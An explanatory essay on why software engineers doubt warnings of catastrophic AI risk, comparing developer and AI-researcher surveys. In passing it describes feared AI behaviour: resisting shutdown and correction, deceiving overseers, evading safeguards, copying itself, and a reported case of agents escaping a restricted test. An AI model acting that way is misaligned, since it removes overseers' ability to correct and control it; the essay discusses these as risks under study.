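# Why software engineers often doubt claims of catastrophic risk from AI

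## The risk claims and the engineers who doubt them

Since 2023, leading AI scientists and the heads of several AI companies have warned that artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. Many software engineers doubt this. Some think it is impossible, some think it is improbable, and others would rather talk about lost jobs, misuse and bad code. Both sides know a good deal about computers, which makes the disagreement harder to explain than one between experts and laypeople.

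### The warning

The argument usually starts with AI companies building systems that are more capable than people at most intellectual work. Nobody has a dependable method of *alignment*, making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, so some of these systems end up with goals that nobody chose. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on. Safety researchers call this pull toward common subgoals "instrumental convergence", and Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, treats it as a fundamental concept in AI safety. A capable enough system would therefore resist correction, and people who noticed too late could not regain control.

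Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that researchers worry an AI system might deceive its overseers, copy itself, evade safeguards and resist shutdown. In the worst version, AI systems also do the research that produces better AI systems, and people can no longer understand or contain the process. None of this requires a machine to become conscious or hate people, though critics often read the argument that way. The article also uses "doom" for a different danger, that people could use AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure. An engineer can take this second danger seriously and still reject the idea that AI systems will escape human control.

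Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", they will "permanently lose control of it", after which "most people could die". A doubter could argue that nobody will build such a system soon, that alignment will improve in the meantime, or that people could regain control after losing it. Christiano finds little comfort in the first objection. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

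*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of major institutions. *Existential risk* is the chance of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. An AI-designed virus that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could recover. An AI system that permanently controlled every government and army would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one.

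People who discuss the subject often give estimates of *p(doom)*, an informal name for the probability a person assigns to AI causing an existential catastrophe. Most of these estimates are not comparable because they cover different outcomes or periods, so an engineer can reject one without rejecting the others. Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of human extinction at 10 to 20%, according to Axios. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, says more than 10% within the next decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris offered "maybe 20%" as the chance that within a year misaligned AI stops people from living normally,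 whether by killing them or through collateral damage such as a major war.

The best-known public version of the warning is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signers, and notes that leaders from Meta had not signed. The organisers kept the text short because, as the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains, people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The sentence gives no probability, date or mechanism, so its signers agree on how to rank the problem but possibly on little else.

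In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, launched a statement with a sharper demand (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text, which asks for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it. Superintelligence here means AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed. One of them was Steve Wozniak, the engineer who co-founded Apple. But the Institute's stated reasons begin with economic displacement and lost liberties and list extinction last, so a signature is weak evidence that the signer expects AI to kill everyone.

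### Software engineers, AI researchers and frontier lab staff

People arguing about what "people in tech" believe tend to conflate three groups. A *software engineer*, or developer, writes and maintains software for a living, usually without training AI models. An *AI researcher* publishes research on AI or machine learning. *Frontier lab* staff work for the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The groups overlap, since the labs employ both programmers and published researchers, but evidence about one group is weak evidence about the others.

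Software developers, academic researchers and staff at AI labs see different sides of AI. A developer at a bank uses it as a finished product, often a coding assistant, and learns in detail where it fails. An academic researcher understands how training works but may have no more access than the developer to systems that a lab has not released. Lab staff can see those systems, but they also tend to have money at stake, and many chose their employer knowing what its founders thought about risk.

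In September 2026, many lab employees spoke publicly about AI risk, but almost nobody else did. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Colleagues publicly agreed with him. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected posts from nine alarmed insiders, one of whom, Anna Wang of Anthropic, called the fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers". According to Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, the Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. That might be because senior people see more, or because the worried ones stay and win promotion. Either way, it isn't evidence about what a developer at a bank thinks. These statements may not even represent opinion within the labs well, because employees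 who thought Coxon was wrong had much less reason to post.

Even within AI research, groups disagree about catastrophic risk. Field asked 111 AI experts to rate, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 and industry respondents 3.57. The industry average is weak evidence about software engineers in general, because it comes from fewer than twenty people in a category for engineers and researchers who work on AI itself.

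### Possibility, likelihood, priority and sincerity

"I doubt it" can mean at least four things in this debate, and a reply to one of them usually misses the others.

A person may doubt that an AI catastrophe is *possible*. One of Field's respondents wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" This objection covers only present methods, so a future method might still lead to general AI. This kind of doubt is also the most vulnerable to new developments, because it assumes a limit that any new model might exceed.

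An engineer can doubt that an AI catastrophe is likely while accepting that it is possible. Armin Ronacher, the software engineer who created the web framework Flask, takes this view in *P(doom)* (Ronacher, 2026). He writes that it is "entirely in the realm of possibility" that an AI agent might break into computing infrastructure and copy itself elsewhere to survive. But he thinks the world is nowhere close to that, and he concludes, "I don't think AI is going to usher in an extinction event."

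Some doubters question whether the danger deserves *priority* now. Another of Field's respondents held that the most pressing current risk is "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". A low probability of catastrophe is not enough to justify this position, because a 1% chance of eight billion deaths is eighty million deaths in expectation, more than for almost any other public danger. The doubter needs a further premise, such as that nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of a hundred, that no useful work is possible until the systems exist, or that talk of extinction draws effort away from harms already under way. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus relies on the last of these in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He grants that AI is doing real harm and argues that constant attention to "end-of-the-world fantasies" has made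 matters worse.

Finally, a person may doubt that the *messenger is sincere*. The technology critic Paris Marx has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that, in Wennerberg's summary, serves to hype AI companies' products and play down ordinary harms. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's public share sale. But according to Constantin, Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested, which is evidence of sincerity. Wennerberg accepts that the researchers mean what they say but thinks their manner makes them unconvincing, because they publish charts when most people who expected extinction within a few years would be frantic.

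Sincerity is the easiest of the four to confuse with the others, and two posts by an engineer show how to keep it separate. Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data transfer tool that much other software relies on. In May 2026, in a post excerpted by bubbles.town, he judged the hype around Mythos, an Anthropic model, to be "primarily marketing". By October, in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), he was telling critics of AI that his project could not ignore vulnerability reports made with its help, because they were "typically accurate and correct". The two posts are consistent, since he distrusted one company's advertising and trusted reports that he could check. Neither post is about extinction, so it would be a mistake to quote the first as an engineer's verdict on existential risk.

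People can accept one kind of risk claim and doubt another, and these combinations matter as much as the kinds. Marcus believes Coxon about what people at the labs think, but disagrees with those people. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Those two answers can be consistent, because a risk can be overstated and still be worth working on.

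### Explaining the doubt

Four explanations of engineers' doubt compete, although more than one may be true of the same person:

- Engineers know from their work how software fails and how far a demonstration is from a dependable system, and they apply that knowledge to AI.
- They distrust AI companies, which profit when people believe that their products are immensely powerful.
- They are defending their standing as the people who judge what computers can do, by marking the warnings off as fiction or hype, a practice that the sociologist Thomas Gieryn named *boundary-work*.
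- They have met the risk arguments only in cartoon form and are unfamiliar with the versions that specialists defend.

All four assume that engineers often doubt claims of catastrophic risk, but this needs testing. Bloggers are easy to find on either side. In *The Education of a Doomer* (2026), the programmer Fernando Borretti describes how he went from optimism about AI to being "extremely concerned", partly through thinking about what happens to people the economy no longer needs. Techopedia also reports that the average AI engineer in a poll by the investment firm Amplify Partners saw around a 40% chance that AI could destroy the world. "AI engineer" is a loose label, and those respondents may not resemble developers in general. Still, the figure is a reason to hesitate before claiming that technical experience teaches people not to worry.

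If engineers doubt the warnings about as much as everyone else does, their doubt needs no explanation specific to engineering. Wennerberg has the impression that hardly anyone outside a small community takes the warnings very seriously. However, the Center for AI Safety cited a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. The impression and the poll may reflect different things, since people can easily agree with a pollster without committing to act on their answer.

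Even if one of the four explanations is right, it doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous. An engineer who has never heard of instrumental convergence may be correct that people will keep control of their machines, and one who has read everything may be wrong. The same is true of believers, whose fear also has causes, such as their colleagues, their years of reading and perhaps, as Wennerberg suggests, a thrill in the idea of the final battle. An explanation can, however, help readers judge how much a group's opinion is worth as evidence. Doubt that comes from relevant knowledge of how such systems behave gives other people some reason to doubt as well, whereas doubt that comes from dislike of a company's sales methods is evidence about the company and should barely change anyone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

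## What developers say worries them about AI

Software engineers may doubt the warnings less than people assume. Large surveys in 2025 and 2026 mostly covered practical matters, such as which tools developers use, whether they like them and whether they trust the code. Hardly any questions came close to extinction or loss of control, but the answers to the closest one suggest that developers were undecided rather than dismissive.

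### The nearest thing to a direct question

Devographics, which runs open online surveys of web developers, held its first survey about AI in February and March 2025. The survey form, *State of AI 2025* (2025), asked people how far they agreed that "AI poses an existential risk to humanity", with five possible answers from "strongly disagree" through "neutral" to "strongly agree". Sacha Greif, who runs the surveys, reported in *What Web Developers Really Think About AI in 2025* (2025) that over 4,000 web developers took part and that most were neutral about this statement, with a slight lean towards optimism.

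Confident sceptics would mostly have chosen "disagree". These developers didn't, which is some evidence against the idea that ordinary programmers dismiss the danger. But a neutral answer is hard to interpret. An engineer might choose it because the odds seem about even, the wording seems too vague, or the subject has never come up. Respondents could skip the statement, but the form had no "don't know" option, so some who chose "neutral" probably meant "don't know".

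The statement also doesn't separate probability from importance. Suppose two engineers both put the chance of extinction at 1%. One might agree with the statement because a 1% chance of losing everyone is a terrible risk, while the other might disagree because extinction almost certainly won't happen. Devographics did not define "existential risk" on the form either, so some people may have thought only of extinction and others of a permanent loss of control.

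The survey's tone may also have led some respondents to answer lightheartedly. Devographics introduced the survey with a joke about whether the robot uprising would arrive before the video game GTA 6, and Greif admitted never having expected to ask web developers about the end of humanity.

Respondents were divided on the sixth statement, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive within ten years. The form described AGI only as "real", thinking artificial intelligence, and many respondents pointed out that nobody has defined it well. Developers who consider an AI catastrophe impossible because they think current AI is a dead end should disagree with the statement, but enough respondents agreed with it that this view can't have been general in the sample.

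These answers are also old. On average, respondents to the 2025 survey produced 28% of their code with AI. A year later the average was 54% according to Greif, or 56% according to the survey's own write-up. People who judged existential risk in early 2025 were thinking of much weaker tools than those they use now, and their opinions may have moved in either direction since.

### Jobs, war and the environment

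For the 2026 edition, Devographics asked 7,258 developers, "Which of these general AI risks and issues are you most concerned about?" *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026* (Greif, 2026) reports that job loss came first, followed by military use and the environment. In *54% AI-Generated and Climbing* (2026), the hosts of the web development podcast Syntax gave figures of 45% for military use and 40% for environmental impact. They also mentioned a takeover by "AI slop" (a flood of poor AI-made content), harm to people's thinking, and rising costs. Respondents must have been able to choose more than one answer, because job loss scored at least 45%, which brings the total for the top three to at least 130%.

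Neither Greif's article nor the podcast gives a score for extinction or loss of control, or makes clear whether Devographics offered either as an answer. The ranking is evidence that developers put catastrophe behind other problems only if the survey offered such an answer and few people chose it. If neither was offered, the ranking shows only which ordinary harms worry developers most. Greif writes that developers tend to care more about their next line of code than about doomsday predictions, but gives no figure, so this counts as the impression of someone who knows the community well.

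Even a complete ranking of developers' concerns would not show how likely they think each harm is. Which harm they are "most concerned" about also depends on how bad it would be, how soon it might come and whether it would affect them personally. A developer might put the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance of losing their own job within three years at 60%, and tick only the box for jobs. Another who expects no catastrophe at all might tick the same box.

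Developers have solid reasons to worry about work. Devographics' *State of Devs 2026*, a broader survey, drew 5,463 people between 5 July and 5 September 2026. Among those who answered a question about changing careers, 26% thought it somewhat or very likely that they would have to do so within five years for reasons beyond their control. Nearly one in ten respondents had lost a job to layoffs in the previous nine months. These figures can't show whether a threatened livelihood also gives people a motive to doubt AI's powers.

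Greif thinks military use scored high partly because the Pentagon's use of AI was in the headlines during the survey. By the same reasoning, loss of control might score higher now, because employees of frontier labs publicly warned about extinction in September 2026, months after the survey closed.

Another podcast offers a small sign that developers can reach the subject unprompted. According to the notes for Working Code's *The AI Anxiety Draft* (2026), the hosts answered the same question about risks, which they credit to a State of Devs survey. They discussed military use, slop and the chance that the tools are making people stupider. Alongside these everyday complaints, they brought up an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a restricted cybersecurity test, a minor example of what safety researchers mean by loss of control. One episode proves little about developers in general,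 but it suggests that they separate ordinary and catastrophic worries less sharply in conversation than when filling in a survey.

### How much developers like AI

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, ran a larger survey, *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), which 30,903 people from 169 countries answered. Of the 14,428 who gave their view of using AI tools in their work, 62% were favourable, 15% neutral and 22% unfavourable.

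Opinion was much more divided in Devographics' State of Devs survey, which asked people for their overall opinion of AI on a nine-point scale from "100% negative" to "100% positive". The published commentary gives the split as 49% positive and 42% negative, but the counts printed beneath it work out at 50% positive, 39% negative and 11% neutral. The counts also only partly support the commentary's description of views as "heavily polarised". Answers cluster on both sides of the middle, at "negative" and "positive", but fewer than 10% of people chose either extreme.

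Different samples may explain part of the 12-point gap between the two surveys. The wording probably contributes too, because Stack Overflow asked about tools at work while Devographics asked about AI as a whole. A developer can like a coding assistant and still dislike what AI is doing to schools, the climate or the job market. The Devographics figure is therefore better evidence of what engineers think about AI's effect on the world, though neither figure measures views on catastrophe specifically.

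Developers' use of AI tools has grown, but their opinion of the tools has worsened. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of respondents used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, the share with a favourable view fell from 72.0% to 59.7%, and the share with an unfavourable view rose from 6.4% to 20.4%. Favourable views recovered slightly in the 2026 survey, but unfavourable ones did not fall. Experience seems to have made a sizeable minority dislike the tools, even as most developers adopted them. However, 71% of daily users were positive in 2026, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Regular use may win people over, or people who like the tools may just use them more.

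### The jump in trust

Stack Overflow also reported that trust in AI's output had leapt in a year. It said that 87% of respondents had some level of trust in 2026, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The 87% comes from adding together four of the six answers that people could choose:

| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
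| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure / I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

In 2025, people chose a degree of trust, such as "somewhat" or "high", or a neutral answer, while in 2026 they chose the conditions under which they trust AI. A developer who checks every line an assistant produces might well have withheld trust in 2025, because trusting something only after checking it is close to what many people mean by not trusting it. In 2026 the same developer, with no change in habits or opinion, would probably choose "when I can easily verify the output" and so join the 87%.

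The total also depends heavily on what counts as trust. 7% are willing to rely on AI for important decisions, and adding those who trust it for many lesser tasks brings the figure to 23%. Stack Overflow blurs the categories further by reporting in its summary that 48% trust AI only for low-risk, easily verifiable tasks, when low-risk tasks were a separate answer that another 16% chose.

The earlier fall in trust has a similar problem. Stack Overflow (2025) announced that trust in AI was at an all-time low in the same year that it added the neutral answer. Among people learning to code, trust fell from 49.1% to 37.4% between 2024 and 2025, but Stack Overflow acknowledges that the new option redistributed responses. Some people who would once have said "somewhat" presumably chose the neutral answer instead. Trust may well have dipped and then recovered, but the published percentages can't show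 by how much, because the company changed the answer options both times.

### Distrust of the tool and doubt about catastrophe

When programmers report low trust in AI, they are judging whether a coding assistant's answers are right today. The extinction warnings are about whether future systems, with more ability and more access, could act against people's intentions and succeed. Low trust is therefore not evidence that programmers reject the warnings, though people sometimes cite it as such.

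Two engineers who tick "I do not trust it for most work tasks" on a survey can draw different conclusions about catastrophic risk from that distrust. One may see an assistant invent a function that doesn't exist and conclude that nothing so clumsy could outwit a government. The other may take the same error as evidence that companies are giving more and more power to unreliable systems, which is close to the alignment researchers' complaint.

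Developers give practical reasons for distrusting AI. In 2025, 45% told Stack Overflow that debugging AI-generated code takes a lot of time. When Stack Overflow asked why they might still turn to another person if AI could do most coding, 75% said they would when they didn't trust the AI's answer, and 62% mentioned ethical or security concerns about code. In 2026, 67% of those who develop with AI used it to generate code in areas they knew well, while only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Developers tend to use AI where they can easily catch its mistakes, which is sensible whatever they believe about the next twenty years.

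JetBrains, which makes programming tools and surveys developers, reports in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that their fears about AI in coding "center on losing control". In coding, losing control means no longer understanding or directing one's own software. The fear is therefore not evidence that these developers accept the safety literature's warnings, just as distrust of AI is not evidence that other developers reject them.

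Developers who like AI tools can also worry about them. In the 2025 Devographics survey, 59% of respondents agreed that AI had made them much more productive, and 60% agreed that relying on it would make developers less skilled overall, so at least 19% must have agreed with both. Devographics promised to make the full dataset available for free. A researcher could use it to compare the existential risk answers of people who say AI has made them more productive with those of people who don't, which would be a far better test than comparing a trust figure from one survey with a risk figure from another.

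### Who fills in the forms

All of these surveys rely, at least in part, on a *self-selected sample*, meaning that the respondents chose to take part. Their answers may not represent developers as a whole, because whatever led them to respond may also affect their views. Suppose that 20% of developers worry about an AI catastrophe, and that they are twice as likely as others to fill in a survey about AI. Worried developers would then make up 33% of the sample, making worry seem much more common than it is. If enthusiasts were more likely to respond, the survey would instead make worry seem less common than it is.

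A bigger sample doesn't fix this. With more than 14,000 answers, Stack Overflow's percentages have a random error of less than one point, but they can still be wrong if the respondents aren't representative of developers. Fewer than half of the 30,903 respondents answered the questions about favourability and trust, which adds a second round of selection. Selection may also occur before the survey begins. In 2026, 64% of respondents said they visited Stack Overflow less for simple questions. Developers who have stopped visiting altogether, many of whom may be the heaviest users of AI, are presumably less likely to hear about the survey.

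Devographics warns in its 2026 write-up, excerpted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026), that a survey about AI probably attracts developers who already use it and care about it. The Syntax hosts made the same point on air. In *The State of AI for Web Development*, a conference talk given in June, Greif (2026) described a gender divide in how respondents saw AI's environmental impact, so a sample with a different balance of men and women could have ranked the environment higher or lower among its worries.

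Statisticians can correct some of this by weighting, which means counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. According to the *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025), JetBrains weighted the answers of the 24,534 developers it surveyed between April and June 2025, but users of its products may still be over-represented. Weighting works for characteristics the pollster knows, such as country of residence. It can't correct for how interested people were in AI before they clicked the link, unless somebody has measured that interest among developers in general.

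The two Devographics surveys about AI also cover only web development. Engineers who write software for aircraft, banks or medical devices work under different rules about failure and might answer differently. These data don't show whether they would be more or less worried.

### The missing probability

No survey appears to have asked a broad sample of software engineers how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, though AI researchers have been asked several times. The data on working developers consist of responses on a five-point agreement scale from early 2025 and a list of concerns from 2026, and neither can be converted into an estimate of how likely developers think a catastrophe is.

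In 2018, Stack Overflow asked developers to name the most dangerous aspect of increasingly advanced AI, and one of the possible answers was machines surpassing human intelligence. The question didn't measure how likely developers thought that danger was, because someone who thought every listed danger was remote would still have to choose one. Choosing that answer also didn't necessarily mean they feared losing control of AI, since a machine could surpass human intelligence and remain under human control.

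Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's 2019 survey of the American public defined risk better than the Devographics statement about existential risk, which didn't specify the size of the harm. In the 2019 questionnaire, reproduced in GovAI's *Appendix B*, respondents first read that a global risk is an uncertain event that could significantly harm at least 10% of the world's population. They then saw five such risks from a longer list. Because the definition sets the size of the harm, respondents who disagree are at least disagreeing about the same event.

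The closest thing to a probability from engineers is still the 40% average in the Amplify Partners poll of "AI engineers". That poll and the survey of web developers, who were mostly neutral, asked different questions, so comparing them doesn't show that people who build with AI are more frightened than people who merely use it. An average is also sensitive to extreme answers. If half of a group said 5% and the other half said 75%, the mean would be 40% even though nobody in the group gave that answer.

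## What AI researchers say, and how the question changes the answer

AI researchers, unlike software engineers in general, have told survey teams how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. The two largest surveys used different questions, so their results can both be true even though they appear to conflict. In one, 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. In the other, half of those asked put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or more.

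### The one thing that worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey run at University College London (UCL). The team emailed 99,516 randomly chosen researchers who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations. The paper appeared in March 2026, but the researchers answered between 20 June and 22 July 2024, so the results describe opinion from more than two years ago.

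The survey included an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the team sorted the 3,718 replies by hand into about 50 categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control made up 4.0% of replies, and existential risk 3.4%. Another 1.4% expressed no worries.

This ranking depends partly on how finely the coders divided the answers. Fears close to existential risk also went into categories called "alignment and control", "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12.0%, because one answer could count in up to three categories and some of these answers were probably about ordinary failures. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, makes a similar point in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat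 of AI?*, writing that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control or alignment. But the leading categories can be merged too. Nearly 25% of replies mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, which is well above even the 12.0% upper limit for existential risk and related fears.

"Malicious use" may also include some catastrophic fears. The category would probably cover both a fear that terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen and a concern about scam emails. According to Karanam, few respondents described specific uses, so it is unclear how many had mass death in mind.

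These worries varied with whether respondents thought AGI is inevitable, which 51% agreed with and 24% disagreed with. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk and alignment (5% against 1%) and much less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). Still, most of those who expected AGI named something other than existential risk and alignment.

The respondents closest to working engineers are those employed by firms. They were more likely than other researchers to name hype (7% versus 4%) and to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, but they were no less likely to name existential risk. Field found a sharper contrast between industry respondents and safety researchers.

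### A probability of extinction

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them took part in its survey in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results. It was published in a journal in October 2025, but the answers are now three years old and are best read as a record of what researchers thought in 2023.

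Each respondent received one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so any large difference between the groups' answers should come from the wording.

| Cause or period in the question | Respondents | Median | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
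| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The medians in the first two rows are inconsistent as probabilities. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall, yet its median is twice as high. One possible reason is that naming a cause makes the outcome easier to picture.

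The doubling also makes the difference look larger than it is. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and many of these researchers chose 5% or 10%. The median can be 5% when 47% of a group says 10% or more, but it has to be at least 10% when 51% does. A shift of four percentage points in that share was enough to double the median, which is the number a newspaper would print.

The median also doesn't show how much the researchers disagreed. On the first question the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compared these researchers with AI models and reports that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. Saying that AI researchers think there is a 5% chance of extinction is therefore misleading, because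 some think there is no chance and others think extinction is more likely than not.

### How 3% and 5% fit together

Suppose 100 researchers each put the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance of serious misuse at 60%. If a pollster asks them how likely extinction is, the median answer is 5%. If the pollster asks for their biggest worry instead, all 100 may write "misuse" and none "extinction", even though their views haven't changed.

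Extinction would also be the top worry of 3% of researchers, much as in the UCL survey, if three in 100 were almost certain of it and the other 97 thought it impossible. The 3% is therefore very weak evidence about probability, as is Devographics' ranking of developers' concerns.

AI Impacts' data resemble the first group. It asked 1,345 of its respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. When Grace and colleagues ordered the scenarios by extreme concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with wrongly set goals came seventh. Researchers from the same pool thus gave extinction a median probability of 5% but ranked misinformation as a greater concern.

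Measured by expected deaths, a 5% chance of extinction would outweigh almost every other worry. Researchers who give that estimate but rank other worries higher must either be ranking by something else, such as how soon a harm will come or whether anyone can do anything about it, or not be confident enough in the estimate to let it guide them.

Some other answers in the AI Impacts survey support the first reading. Respondents read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI would carry out people's instructions to the letter, even when the result isn't what they want. 54% said this was a very important problem or among the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. They were separating importance from urgency, as many doubters do. Still, 70% wanted society to give AI safety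 research a higher priority than it had.

### How firm the numbers are

Evidence also supports the second reading, because researchers' forecasts can change a great deal with the wording of the question. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though occupations are made of tasks and the dates should be close.

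Estimates of small probabilities may be even less stable. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, one group saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before giving answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. AI Impacts describes this result in its *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey, and argues that it doesn't undermine the 5% median. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many survey respondents also gave 10% or more, which is too high to be a rounded version of a tiny probability.

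That is a good answer to the charge that people rounded up, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that many respondents had no probability in mind until they were asked for one on a form. However, respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest. If the 5% came only from inattention, their figures should have been lower.

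Other surveys don't ask for probabilities, which can make their answers ambiguous. In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked language-processing researchers whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. According to Grace and colleagues, 36% of the 327 respondents agreed. "Plausible" might mean 1% to one person and 30% to another, so some who disagreed may have thought a catastrophe more likely than some who agreed.

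The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 of its members. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Criminals could do enormous damage with systems that fall short of AGI, so this figure isn't an estimate of risk. In the same survey, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly, which suggests they didn't think AI was harmless.

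### The case against the AI Impacts survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part in AI Impacts' survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some require respondents to assume that people will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task. He argues that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

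His point about the assumption applies to one important question put to all respondents, about how good or bad such a machine would be for humanity in the long run. On that question, the median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome was also 5%, though the mean was only 9%. His point does not apply to the three extinction questions in the table, which refer to "future AI advances" without assuming that such a machine will ever be built.

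Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. That fairly describes the first question, but the second names a broad mechanism, loss of control, and the answers to it were slightly higher.

Dietterich's more serious objection is that most respondents were not "performing a careful risk analysis" and did not have to defend their numbers. AI Impacts largely accepts this, describing the forecasts as rough estimates and saying that experts' predictions are often inconsistent. It replies that the survey disproves the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. That seems right. The 5% figure is good evidence that concern was common among researchers in 2023, but not a reliable measure of the size of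 the danger.

AI Impacts also admits it can't tell what respondents were imagining. "Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers both everyone dying and people surviving but permanently losing control. Some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction, so the claim that "researchers see a 5% chance of extinction" may overstate even the median view.

### Who answered

AI Impacts has received money from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Critics suspect that this funding influenced the questions or attracted worried respondents. The UCL team also has a position, since its paper presents the 3% figure as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term risks.

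The invitation from AI Impacts said the survey was about the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few can have quit when they got to the questions about extinction. People with a strong interest in AI risk may have been keener to take part. The strongest evidence that they didn't produce the 5% median is that it was the same among respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

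*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how a heavily self-selected group, a Harvard audience at an event on the subject, answered almost the same question beforehand. Their median answer fell between 40% and 60%, and their mean was 50.5%. Self-selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the question had an extra qualification and the event took place more than two years later.

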